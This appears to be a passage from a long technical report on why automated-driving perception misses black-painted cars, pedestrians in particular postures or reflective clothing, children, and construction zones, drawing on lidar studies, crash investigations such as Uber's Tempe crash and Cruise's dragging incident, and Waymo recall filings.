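*Modeling and Estimating LIDAR Intensity for Automotive Surfaces Using Gaussian Process Regression* (Eken, Coşkun and Yılmaz, 2025) reuses the Singapore team's results for seven finishes and one of the sensors, a Velodyne VLS-128. The team had turned steel panels, each 50 centimetres square, from 0 to 70 degrees in steps of 5, and the paper analyses the readings taken at 2.5, 5, 10 and 30 metres. At short range, gloss white gave the highest intensity. Metallic red returned a strong signal head-on, but its intensity fell quickly as the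 panel turned, while white's changed less. At 30 metres, the intensity of a gloss green came close to that of white.

Intensity did not fall with the square of distance as the formula predicts. Eken and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the sensor's gain settings and mirror-like reflection. Calibration could be another. According to *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026), Velodyne says it calibrates the intensities of a smaller model, the VLP-16, so that they don't depend on distance. A calibrated intensity describes how reflective a surface is, but not how close the sensor is to missing it. Even a point with low intensity gives the detector a position. A test that ends at 30 metres also can't show where a lidar with a quoted range of up to 245 metres starts to miss dark paint.

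In a short workshop paper titled *Demo*, Sabiha, Guo and colleagues (2022) counted the lidar points from two objects, a cardboard sheet measuring 30 by 61 centimetres and a traffic cone 71 centimetres tall. They set up an Ouster OS1 lidar on an automated car and recorded each object in its original colour and again after spraying it with automotive paint.

| Object and distance | Original colour | Silver | Metallic blue | Jet black |
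|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard, 6.1 m | 296 points | not tested | 295 | 291 |
| Cone, 4.9 m | 296 points | 291 | 295 | not tested |
| Cone, 6.1 m | 46 points | 25 | 9 | not tested |

The blue cone's count fell from 295 points at 4.9 metres to 9 at 6.1 metres, but the unpainted cone also lost most of its points. Moving an object that far should reduce both the returned power and the number of pulses that hit it by only about 36%. Something other than paint probably removed many of the points, perhaps the software step that cropped the cone out of the scene. Cardboard painted the same blue still returned 295 points at 6.1 metres, and black paint reduced the cardboard's count by only five. However, the counts 296, 295 and 291 appear for two objects of different shape at different distances, which suggests a copying error. The blue cone did return only a fifth as many points as the orange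 one at 6.1 metres, although the orange cone had a reflective strip.

*Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (Lötscher, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect for black plastic. A small robot lidar detected white tubes at up to 10 metres, its specified limit, but black ones only up to 3 metres. Radar detected the white tubes at up to 7 metres and the black ones at up to 7.5, and a depth camera detected both at up to 6 metres.

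The researchers measured the tubes' reflectance with a red laser. Averaged over both polarisations, it was about 8.7% for white and 2.5% for black. By the square-root rule, the lidar should therefore have a range of 5.4 metres on black. The range in the test was shorter, possibly because the black tubes reflected less of the lidar's infrared light than of the red light, or because their curved surface reflected it away from the sensor. The loss of range had little effect on a model racing car on a track with black walls along half its length. Adding the depth camera to the lidar shortened the average lap of 7.7 seconds by only 0.04 seconds.

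Newer sensors still show the effect. Song and Harmening (2025), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Angular, Range, and Reflectance Influences on Laser scanners*, tested a RoboSense Airy, a compact automotive-grade lidar, on 30-centimetre targets of 1.4%, 10% and 95% reflectance. At 15 metres the black target returned no points. If reflectance alone caused this, the square-root rule implies that the same lidar would lose a 5% surface by 28 metres. But the test can't locate the limit precisely, because only about one scan line crossed a target at 15 metres and they made a single scan for each setting. The white target caused a different problem at 5 metres, where its points scattered by about 32 millimetres around a flat plane, possibly because the strong return saturated the receiver.

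Many lidar specification sheets state maximum range for a given target reflectance (*Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities*), but range in use can be much shorter. SPIE's *Can you see me?* reports an April 2022 test of eight automotive lidars on matt targets with 10% reflectance. The manufacturers claimed ranges of 100 or 200 metres, but the sensors rarely detected a target beyond 50 metres. The targets were as narrow as a small child, so fewer pulses hit them than would hit a car. When a highly reflective sign stood next to a target, the likelihood of detection fell to between 24% and 65%.

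### Tests on whole cars

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes a rainy-day scene in which the lidar of a commercial automated driving system returned nearly zero points from a black car but a normal number from a white car beside it. The paper attributes this to the black car's reflectance falling below the sensor's threshold, and says such cases are rare. The white car shows that the rain had not disabled the lidar, but this one scene isn't enough to separate the effect of the black paint from that of the water on it or the angle of the car's panels.

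Rain can make a dark surface easier or harder for lidar to detect, depending on how heavy the rain is. In road tests for *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, a black sheet up to 30 metres away returned more points in rain of 10 millimetres an hour than in clear weather. The researchers think water droplets temporarily made the sheet more reflective. In rain of 20 millimetres an hour or more, the sheet returned no points, even at 10 metres.

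A black car that returns no lidar pulses still blocks the ones that would have reached the road behind it, which leaves a gap in the point cloud. Software could treat such a gap as a possible obstacle, but Song and Harmening cite earlier work in which wet roads also often failed to return pulses, so a gap may not mean there is an obstacle.

A camera may still detect the car, but most of the methods tested in the fusion benchmark tended to fail when only the lidar data was disrupted, because they depended heavily on lidar. A black car is also harder for a camera to pick out at night, so both sensors may miss it.

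The best evidence against a large effect also comes from whole cars. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* (2023) compared a black and a white car of the same model on a straight road in Nevada at night. Each car drove away from the lidar at 20 km/h, out to 100 metres. Up to 80 metres, the white car's returns were about 10% more intense, and beyond that the difference nearly vanished. Both cars returned almost the same number of points at every distance.

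This result fits the formula if the black car stayed above the detection threshold out to 100 metres. The number plate and lamps on the rear of a car also return light, whatever the paint. A 10% difference in intensity is far smaller than the gap between reflectances of 80% and 5%, so this black paint may have reflected more infrared light than typical carbon-black paint. The test covers one car model from one direction in dry conditions, which is a common view in traffic but not the most difficult one.

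Lidar can detect even an extremely dark car at close range. According to Guidehouse Insights, an Ouster lidar about 10 metres away detected the general shape of a car coated in Vantablack, a carbon-nanotube material that reflects almost no light. Ouster, the sensor's maker, estimated that the lidar would lose the car at about 20 metres.

In an older test, described in *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) placed sheets of paper in eight colours about 2.4 metres from two lidars. The average distances measured by the RS-LiDAR differed by at most 22.8 millimetres, with black appearing closest. Those measured by the VLP-16 differed by 1.9 millimetres, although the paper's text gives the maximum error as 0.1. Their conclusion that colour has little effect on measured distance is reasonable for surfaces that return a signal. But the returned power at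 2.4 metres is more than 400 times what it would be at 50 metres, so the test provides little evidence about whether a lidar would lose a black car farther away.

### Black paint that reflects infrared light

A surface looks black because it absorbs visible light, but it doesn't have to absorb infrared light. European Coatings' *Benzylcyanocoumarin-based NIR reflective coatings enhance LiDAR detection and thermal management* summarises a 2025 paper by Jang and colleagues on a two-layer black coating that replaces carbon black with other colourants. The coating reflects less than 5% of visible light, but reflects 67.8% of infrared light at 905 nanometres and 48.8% at 1,550 nanometres.

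According to the summary, the new coating improves lidar detection by up to eight times over carbon black. If that refers to reflectance, ordinary black paint reflects about 8.5% of light at 905 nanometres. The lidar in the worked example would then detect the ordinary paint at 65 metres and the new coating at 184 metres, so eight times the reflectance gives 2.8 times the range.

*Chemists develop highly reflective black paint to make objects more visible* (2024) describes a paint made with hollow particles of titanium dioxide, a white pigment that the chemists turned black with sodium borohydride. Two commercial lidars easily detected this paint but did not readily detect a version made with carbon black. Block and colleagues instead added metal particles to standard black paint, which made it more visible to a lidar at every distance and angle they tested in the laboratory.

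These results apply to fresh samples. Jang and colleagues' coating kept its colour through nine days of ultraviolet light and survived heating to 120 °C, but these tests alone don't show how it would perform after ten years outdoors. Repairs with ordinary black paint would also leave a patch that is dark to lidar on an otherwise reflective car.

New paint can't make black cars already on the road easier for lidar to detect unless their owners respray them. Brian Daugherty, then chief technology officer of the US Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association, said in FenderBender's *How Your Paint Department Affects Self-Driving Technology* that automated vehicles would have to cope with every existing car, including those with poorly reflecting or custom paint, and that other sensors would have to help when lidar had trouble with a colour. New car paint also can't help lidar detect other dark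 objects, such as tyres on the road or a pedestrian in a black coat.

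## Why people in certain positions, postures and clothes are missed

People vary in more ways than cars do. They bend, fall, push bicycles, stand half behind parked vans and cross where there is no crossing. All of these affect what the sensors record, and some also affect what the software predicts the person will do next. In two of the best-documented collisions between automated cars and pedestrians, the sensors detected the person well before impact, but the software then failed to classify her, predict her path or track her position correctly.

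### How a body's shape and surroundings affect detection

The camera in the earlier example has a focal length of 1,660 pixels. In its image, an adult 1.75 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, standing 40 metres away, is about 73 pixels high and 25 wide. If the same person lies in the road with their feet towards the car, they are about 12 pixels high and 21 wide, a seventh of the area. Their outline also changes from a tall shape with a head on top to a low lump. A detector trained mostly on images of people standing or walking has had few examples of that lump labelled "person".

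Detectors can also miss people who are partly hidden behind an object. A parked car with a bonnet one metre high hides 57% of an adult 1.75 metres tall and 83% of a child 1.2 metres tall. If the detector draws a box around only the visible part of the adult, its IoU with a box around the whole body is 0.43, which a standard test counts as a miss.

In a crowd, duplicate removal can delete a real person's box. This can happen when two people of the same size stand so close together that their boxes are offset by less than a third of a box's width.

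A carried or pushed object can make a person look like another class of object. When someone pushes a bicycle, the visible wheels and frame may favour the label "bicycle" over "pedestrian". The planner may still avoid the object under either label, but doing so depends on predicting where the object will go, and software often predicts different movements for different classes. Many predictions also depend on location. A developer may assume that pedestrians cross at crossings and that bicycles travel along lanes. These assumptions are usually right, but both fail when someone walks a bicycle across a road away from a crossing.

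### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running test software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crossing, as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The human operator was looking down. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the software's records to reconstruct what it did.

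The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its goal. The history was the list of places where the sensors had detected the object, which gave its velocity. The goal came from the object's class and location, so a vehicle in a lane usually had the goal of continuing along it. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the history. An object classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

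| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
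| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Neither prediction resembled her actual movement. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second covers 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane, in 2.6 seconds. The software had enough positions to work out that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but it discarded them each time it reclassified her. When it kept one class long enough to build a new history, the goal it assigned her led it to predict that she would travel along the left lane instead of across it.

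At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent braking on false alarms, and to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact, when it also started to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

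The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the delay affected the car's ability to stop in time. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h. It was about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane, and only 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. If the car had started braking then, within the same limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph (56 km/h). The car was capable of braking harder than Uber's limits allowed. At 0.92 g, the average deceleration the Tempe police calculated for that stretch of road, it could have stopped in about 21 metres.

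The crash is strong evidence of a design flaw, because the software would have discarded the history of any object whose class kept changing. It is weaker evidence about which feature confused the classifier. The woman wore a dark coat, pushed a bicycle without side reflectors and crossed the road at night away from a crosswalk, and nobody repeated the car's approach with only one of these features changed. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that number doesn't measure how often anyone had crossed in front of a car in this way.

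The NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the missing crossing and to a design that didn't consider jaywalkers. According to its description, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but could still predict a crossing path from their velocity if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. This explains a bad prediction, but it doesn't explain why the classifier labeled her "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

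The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's software switched it off while driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, but slowing the car also gave her time to walk clear.

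After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber's estimate is for a case its engineers already knew, so it doesn't show how the new version would handle a different unusual pedestrian. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors.

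### The person under the Cruise car

A perception system can also lose track of a person it has already identified. Koopman (2024), a safety analysis from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A woman crossing against the signal stopped in traffic, and a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

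Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Up to the first impact, the perception system had worked. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's finding that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. After that, three errors followed one another, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*:

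1. The woman fell out of the lidar's view, and the system no longer knew where she was. The car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped.
2. The software classified the frontal collision as a side collision. For a side collision, it was designed to pull over to the kerb rather than stay where it was.
3. It failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it tried to move over.

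The car drove forward for about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

A car's own body can hide someone from a roof sensor. Suppose a lidar sits two metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is one metre high and two metres ahead of the sensor. The lowest unobstructed laser pulse then reaches the road two metres beyond the bonnet. A person lying flat in that gap can be entirely below the pulse's path, even if the same sensor detected them a second earlier. Sensors lower on the car can cover part of this area, but a developer has to install them and train the detector on their data.

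The system could also have inferred that she was under the car. It had tracked a person directly in front of the car, the car had then hit something, and nobody had appeared on the other side. A human driver with the same evidence would suspect this.

Cruise treated the problem as repeatable and recalled the affected software versions, which ran on 950 vehicles. In recall text quoted by NHTSA, Cruise said the fault could arise when one of its cars hits a person who is lying or crouching in front of it. Cruise also said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. By this description, the update corrects the car's response to the collision, so the woman would not have been dragged. The description doesn't establish that the sensors could now detect someone lying under the car.

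Koopman points out that the published reports by Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel exclude safety engineering from their scope. They therefore identify what went wrong in one collision but do not determine whether Cruise should have foreseen a person on the ground in front of its car.

### Reflective clothing and emergency brakes

In a controlled test, unlike a crash investigation, researchers can change one feature and keep the rest the same. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by car insurers, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested how clothing affects automatic braking in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They used three 2023 SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three rely on one or more cameras to brake automatically for pedestrians, and two also have radar.

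Each car approached a crossing at night at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips three centimetres wide on its limbs and joints. This pattern resembles the strips on road workers' clothing and helps human drivers recognise a person by their movement. The researchers lit the crossing to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux; the US highway authority recommends 20 lux.

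The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact with low-beam headlights, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
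| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in every run except one with the strips at 10 lux, in which it slowed by 82%. Over all 167 runs, the Honda hit the dummy in 84%, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%.

The Mazda's response to the strips is the clearest result. At 20 lux, it slowed by 84% for a dummy in plain black but didn't slow when the same clothing had strips on it. The Honda's results under street lighting suggest the same effect. Without street lighting, it didn't slow for plain black either, so the strips can't have made it worse. High beams helped both cars. With high beams and no street lighting, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68% for a dummy in black.

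Kidd and Spivey suggest that the detectors may have registered the bright strips as separate pieces rather than as one person. That would fit the camera's view at night, when black clothing merges with the background and only the strips are visible. The researchers couldn't inspect the detectors' internals, so they couldn't tell whether the detector never produced a box, gave it too low a score, or produced one that the braking logic then rejected. Radar didn't solve the problem. Two of the three cars had it and two failed, so at least one car with radar failed.

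The smaller differences, such as the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothing under brighter light, may be chance, because each setting was tested only about twice. The 167 runs covered 26 settings for each of three cars, and the researchers stopped testing a setting early if the result was consistent. The result for the strips is less likely to be chance, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any run at any of three light levels, with the dummy crossing from either side.

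Official tests may have contributed to the weakness. The dummies in IIHS's standard tests wear a black shirt and blue trousers. The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest night rating, in tests with dummies dressed this way. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for one appearance, and they recommend varying the clothes. Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, according to CarSifu's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests*.

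Their dummy wore strips on black, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow, which might preserve the outline of the body. The motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested such clothing later the same year. It drove cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the track, by day and by night (Carrier Management, 2025). The cars were four sedans from 2024 and 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*.

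By day, the cars avoided a dummy in orange and yellow high-visibility clothing in 95% of runs. At night, the effect of the clothing varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Overall, night-time avoidance rose from 0% in AAA's 2019 tests to 60% in these tests, so failure rates from older models are a poor guide to new cars.

These tests are more realistic than most in this field because they used complete production cars that had to brake. But the cars' driver-assistance systems depend mainly on cameras. A robotaxi with several lidars also measures a body's shape without street lighting, so the tests don't show how often it would miss the same clothing.

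### Children, adults and skin tone

Children can be harder to detect than adults at a distance because they take up fewer pixels. In the example camera, a child 1.2 metres tall is 50 pixels high at 40 metres, while the adult is 73. A detector that needs 73 pixels to recognise a person would not recognise the child until 27 metres. Vassilev and colleagues give a stopping distance of 26 metres from 48 km/h on dry asphalt, so the difference in height alone can cut the margin from 14 metres to 1.

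In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 real street images, to which they had added 20,115 age labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels. Detection accuracy was 19.67% higher for adults than for children, and 7.52% higher for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. The skin-tone gap grew in images with low brightness or low contrast. A revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a 20.14% gap between adults and children and presents age as the main problem.

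In an earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern also found lower accuracy for people with darker skin, using a large collection of American driving images. They tested whether time of day or objects blocking the view of pedestrians explained the gap, and found that neither did.

The evidence is stronger for age than for skin tone. The age comparison rests on almost six times as many labels, and a child's smaller size is an obvious reason for a difference. Labellers often have to judge skin tone from very few pixels, in whatever light there was, because a face 15 centimetres wide spans about six pixels at 40 metres and clothes cover most of the rest of the body. Clothing, distance and lighting may also differ between the groups in ways that the labels don't record.

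Both studies tested research models on camera images, one frame at a time. A deployed system uses different training data, combines many frames and may have lidar, so the percentages don't show what share of children or darker-skinned people a robotaxi would miss. The gaps still give developers a reason to measure detection separately for each group, at matched distances and light levels, because an average over all pedestrians would hide them.

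### A child who came into view too late

In some collisions, the detector may have worked as well as it could. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She then crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it, into the path of the Waymo car, which was coming the other way at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries.

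In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, Waymo says its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, neither her size nor her posture caused a misdetection, and better training of the detector would not have helped, because the SUV hid her until then.

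Waymo also says a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate comes from the company's own model of a human driver approaching at the same speed as the Waymo car. A more cautious driver might have been going more slowly.

If the Waymo car had been going slower than 15.9 mph instead of 17 mph when it started braking, it would have stopped before reaching the place of impact, assuming it braked equally hard from the same point. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. For the Waymo car, that reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9.

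The street's 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point, where the limit was 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible but unproven, because the car could also have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by that point with a gentle acceleration of under 1 m/s².

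NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) focuses on whether the car drove carefully enough given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around it. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB, which has video from the school and the car, says it was in the queue at the stop sign. This difference matters for prediction because children often get out of cars queuing outside a school in the morning, and software could predict this even when its sensors can't detect them.

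The NTSB has confirmed from video that the car braked before the impact, but its preliminary account gives no detection time, so Waymo is still the only source for its claim of immediate detection. The board had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a later report on a separate inquiry, mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

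## Road layouts, obstacles and visibility conditions that cause repeated failures

In Santa Monica, an SUV hid a child until she stepped out from behind it. Many other failures involve visible objects, such as a pole, a row of cones or a sign at a closed ramp, that the software misses, misjudges or gives lower priority than something else.

Much of the evidence comes from recall filings, in which a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. The descriptions are often only a few sentences long, so a recall establishes that the vehicles behaved dangerously, but not always that perception was at fault. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that detect water on flooded roads and slow but may not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on Waymo's school-bus recall, describes an incident in which a car slowed to 5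 mph for the bus and then drove on too early.

### Lane splits and unclear markings

Lane-keeping software typically finds the painted lines in a camera image, fits a curve to each, and steers midway between the left and right curves. This works as long as the software picks the right pair of lines. Where an exit leaves the road, the line between two lanes splits, and a triangle of paved ground called the gore opens between the branches. The gore often ends at a barrier.

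Suppose a car is driving in a lane 3.6 metres wide, just to the right of a gore, and the line between the lane and the gore has worn away. The software may take the line on the far side of the gore as the left edge of the lane. Where the gore is one metre wide, this shifts the apparent middle of the lane half a metre to the left. Where the gore is three metres wide, the shift is 1.5 metres, which puts the car partly inside it. If the worn line then becomes clear again, the software detects two solid lines about a lane's width apart with smooth asphalt between them, so the gore looks like a lane unless the road authority has painted chevrons there.

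When road crews move a lane, traces of the old line often remain, and low sun on a wet road can make them brighter than the new paint. The software then has to choose between two plausible lines. An attacker can exploit the same weakness with false markings.

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot drove into the gore between the lanes of US Highway 101 and a left exit to State Route 85 in Mountain View, California. It hit a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of the concrete barrier, at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died. In its 2020 report, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of limitations in the software that processed the camera images.

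The car also failed to respond to the barrier. Once it was no longer following another vehicle, it accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that the driver had set. Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance systems to detect a crash attenuator, and they didn't detect this one, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked. An earlier crash had crushed the attenuator, which made the impact worse.

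The NTSB's finding directly implicates perception, and data from the car showed that Autopilot had also steered towards the same gore on 27 February and 19 March. The driver had corrected it within about two seconds each time. Together with the crash, these errors strongly suggest a trigger at that location. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of the trips on which Autopilot passed the gore correctly, and the three errors don't separate the effect of the markings from that of the road's shape. The NTSB's probable cause also included the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and his overreliance on Autopilot.

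### Towed vehicles, poles, chains and gates

A tracker estimates a vehicle's position, speed and heading. Since cars don't slide sideways in normal driving, prediction software often assumes that a car will move in the direction it points. A towed car can break this assumption for as long as the tow lasts. If a pickup is towed at 10 metres per second while pointing 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, software that extrapolates along its heading would place it almost seven metres to the side after two seconds. The software would then treat the road ahead as clear, although the pickup would still be there.

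In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a Waymo car hit a backwards-facing pickup that a tow truck was pulling at an angle across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck kept pointing in different directions. By this account, the sensors had not missed the pickup. The second collision shows that the error was repeatable for this pickup at this angle. Waymo inferred a wider problem with towed vehicles and recalled the software on 444 cars.

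Waymo's next recall followed a crash on 21 May 2024, when a driverless car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. Driving software needs to distinguish objects the car must avoid from those it can touch, such as overhanging twigs, or the car would stop unnecessarily. Waymo said the software had given the pole a low damage score, which meant that a collision was predicted to cause little harm. The pole's base was level with the road surface, without a kerb, and the car's map did not show a hard edge there.

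The software gave the pole a score, so the sensors had probably detected something there. The mistake seems closer to misclassifying an object than to missing one. Waymo recalled 672 cars after this single collision because it reasonably inferred that the same software would underrate similar poles, although nobody showed that it had underrated any others.

Chains and gates are harder to detect. In the example camera from earlier, a chain two centimetres thick is about one pixel thick at 30 metres. At that distance, a lidar with a vertical spacing of 0.2 degrees has scan lines ten centimetres apart, so a level chain can lie between two of them. A sagging chain will cross a few, but it may return only isolated points, which software often deletes as noise. Many pulses pass between the bars of a gate and reach the road behind, so the gap between the gateposts can look open.

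Waymo reported at least 16 low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 recalled vehicles, all running software older than the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo filed the recall six months after that release. There is much stronger evidence of a repeated failure here than in the pole case, because many collisions involved the same kind of barrier, but it is less clear that perception was at fault. A list of collisions doesn't show whether the detector missed a chain or the planner treated it as harmless.

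### Cones and closed ramps

Roadworks change which parts of the road a car may use, often overnight, and the car's stored map may still show the old layout. The software has to infer the new layout from signs, cones and barriers, and give it priority over the map.

People easily interpret a line of cones as a barrier, but a detector picks out the cones as separate small objects. US guidance allows the spacing along a closed lane, in feet, to reach twice the speed limit in miles per hour, so on a 65 mph road the cones can be 130 feet (40 metres) apart, and a car can easily fit through each gap. In the example camera, a cone 0.9 metres high is about 15 pixels high at 100 metres. Even if the detector marks every cone correctly, another part of the software still has to infer that they form a line, which side of it is closed and where the closure ends.

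This weakness appeared repeatedly in Waymo's freeway service in 2026. Waymo reported the dates and causes for April and May in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and California's regulator cited the November incident.

| Date | Place | Events | What the cars did | Cause according to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone | Did not recognise the signs |
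| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 cars | Entered a construction closure | Not specified |

The first 13 events led to the June recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. For Phoenix, Waymo reports a recognition failure, so by its own account perception was at fault. The detector may have missed the signs, for example, or the software may have read them without connecting them to the ramp the car was about to take. Waymo responded partly by improving its cars' awareness of freeway closures. Advance notice of a planned closure helps in either case, so this change doesn't show which error occurred.

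Waymo says that in the Bay Area the cars may have inappropriately prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both. Either fault can produce the same manoeuvre. In a simplified example, a planner has to choose between staying in a lane with a hazard ahead, at a penalty of 5, and moving into a lane that may be closed. The expected penalty for moving is the planner's estimate of the chance that the lane is closed, multiplied by the penalty for entering a closed lane.

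| Software | Estimated chance of closure | Penalty for a closed lane | Expected penalty for moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | 90% | 20 | 18 | Stay |
| Fails to recognise the zone | 20% | 20 | 4 | Move |
| Sets the wrong priority | 90% | 4 | 3.6 | Move |

In the second row, better detection would keep the car out of the closed lane. In the third row, the perception system has correctly reported a probable closure, and even perfect detection would only raise the expected penalty from 3.6 to 4, which is still below 5. The developer would have to change the penalty. An outsider watching the two cars could not tell them apart, but an engineer could by checking the car's records to see whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car moved.

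Waymo has such records but hasn't said how the seven events divide between the two causes. Its public statement, quoted in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, refers only to performance around construction zones. The remedy doesn't show how the events divide either. According to the first version of NHTSA's filing, from 17 June, new software would avoid construction zones and detect when the car was in one. The July version adds that the update gives construction zones a more appropriate priority over other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo therefore changed both recognition and priority, as a cautious company would even if only one had failed.

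Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in May, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that the car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. The car may have accelerated because its software took the road to be open or because its planner was trying to get clear of something, and Slade's account fits both explanations.

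The event count also overstates the number of independent failures. The 13 events took place on only three days, and cars running the same software may have reached the same closure one after another. The events are good evidence that the error repeats in a given scene, but weaker evidence that it occurs at many different construction sites.

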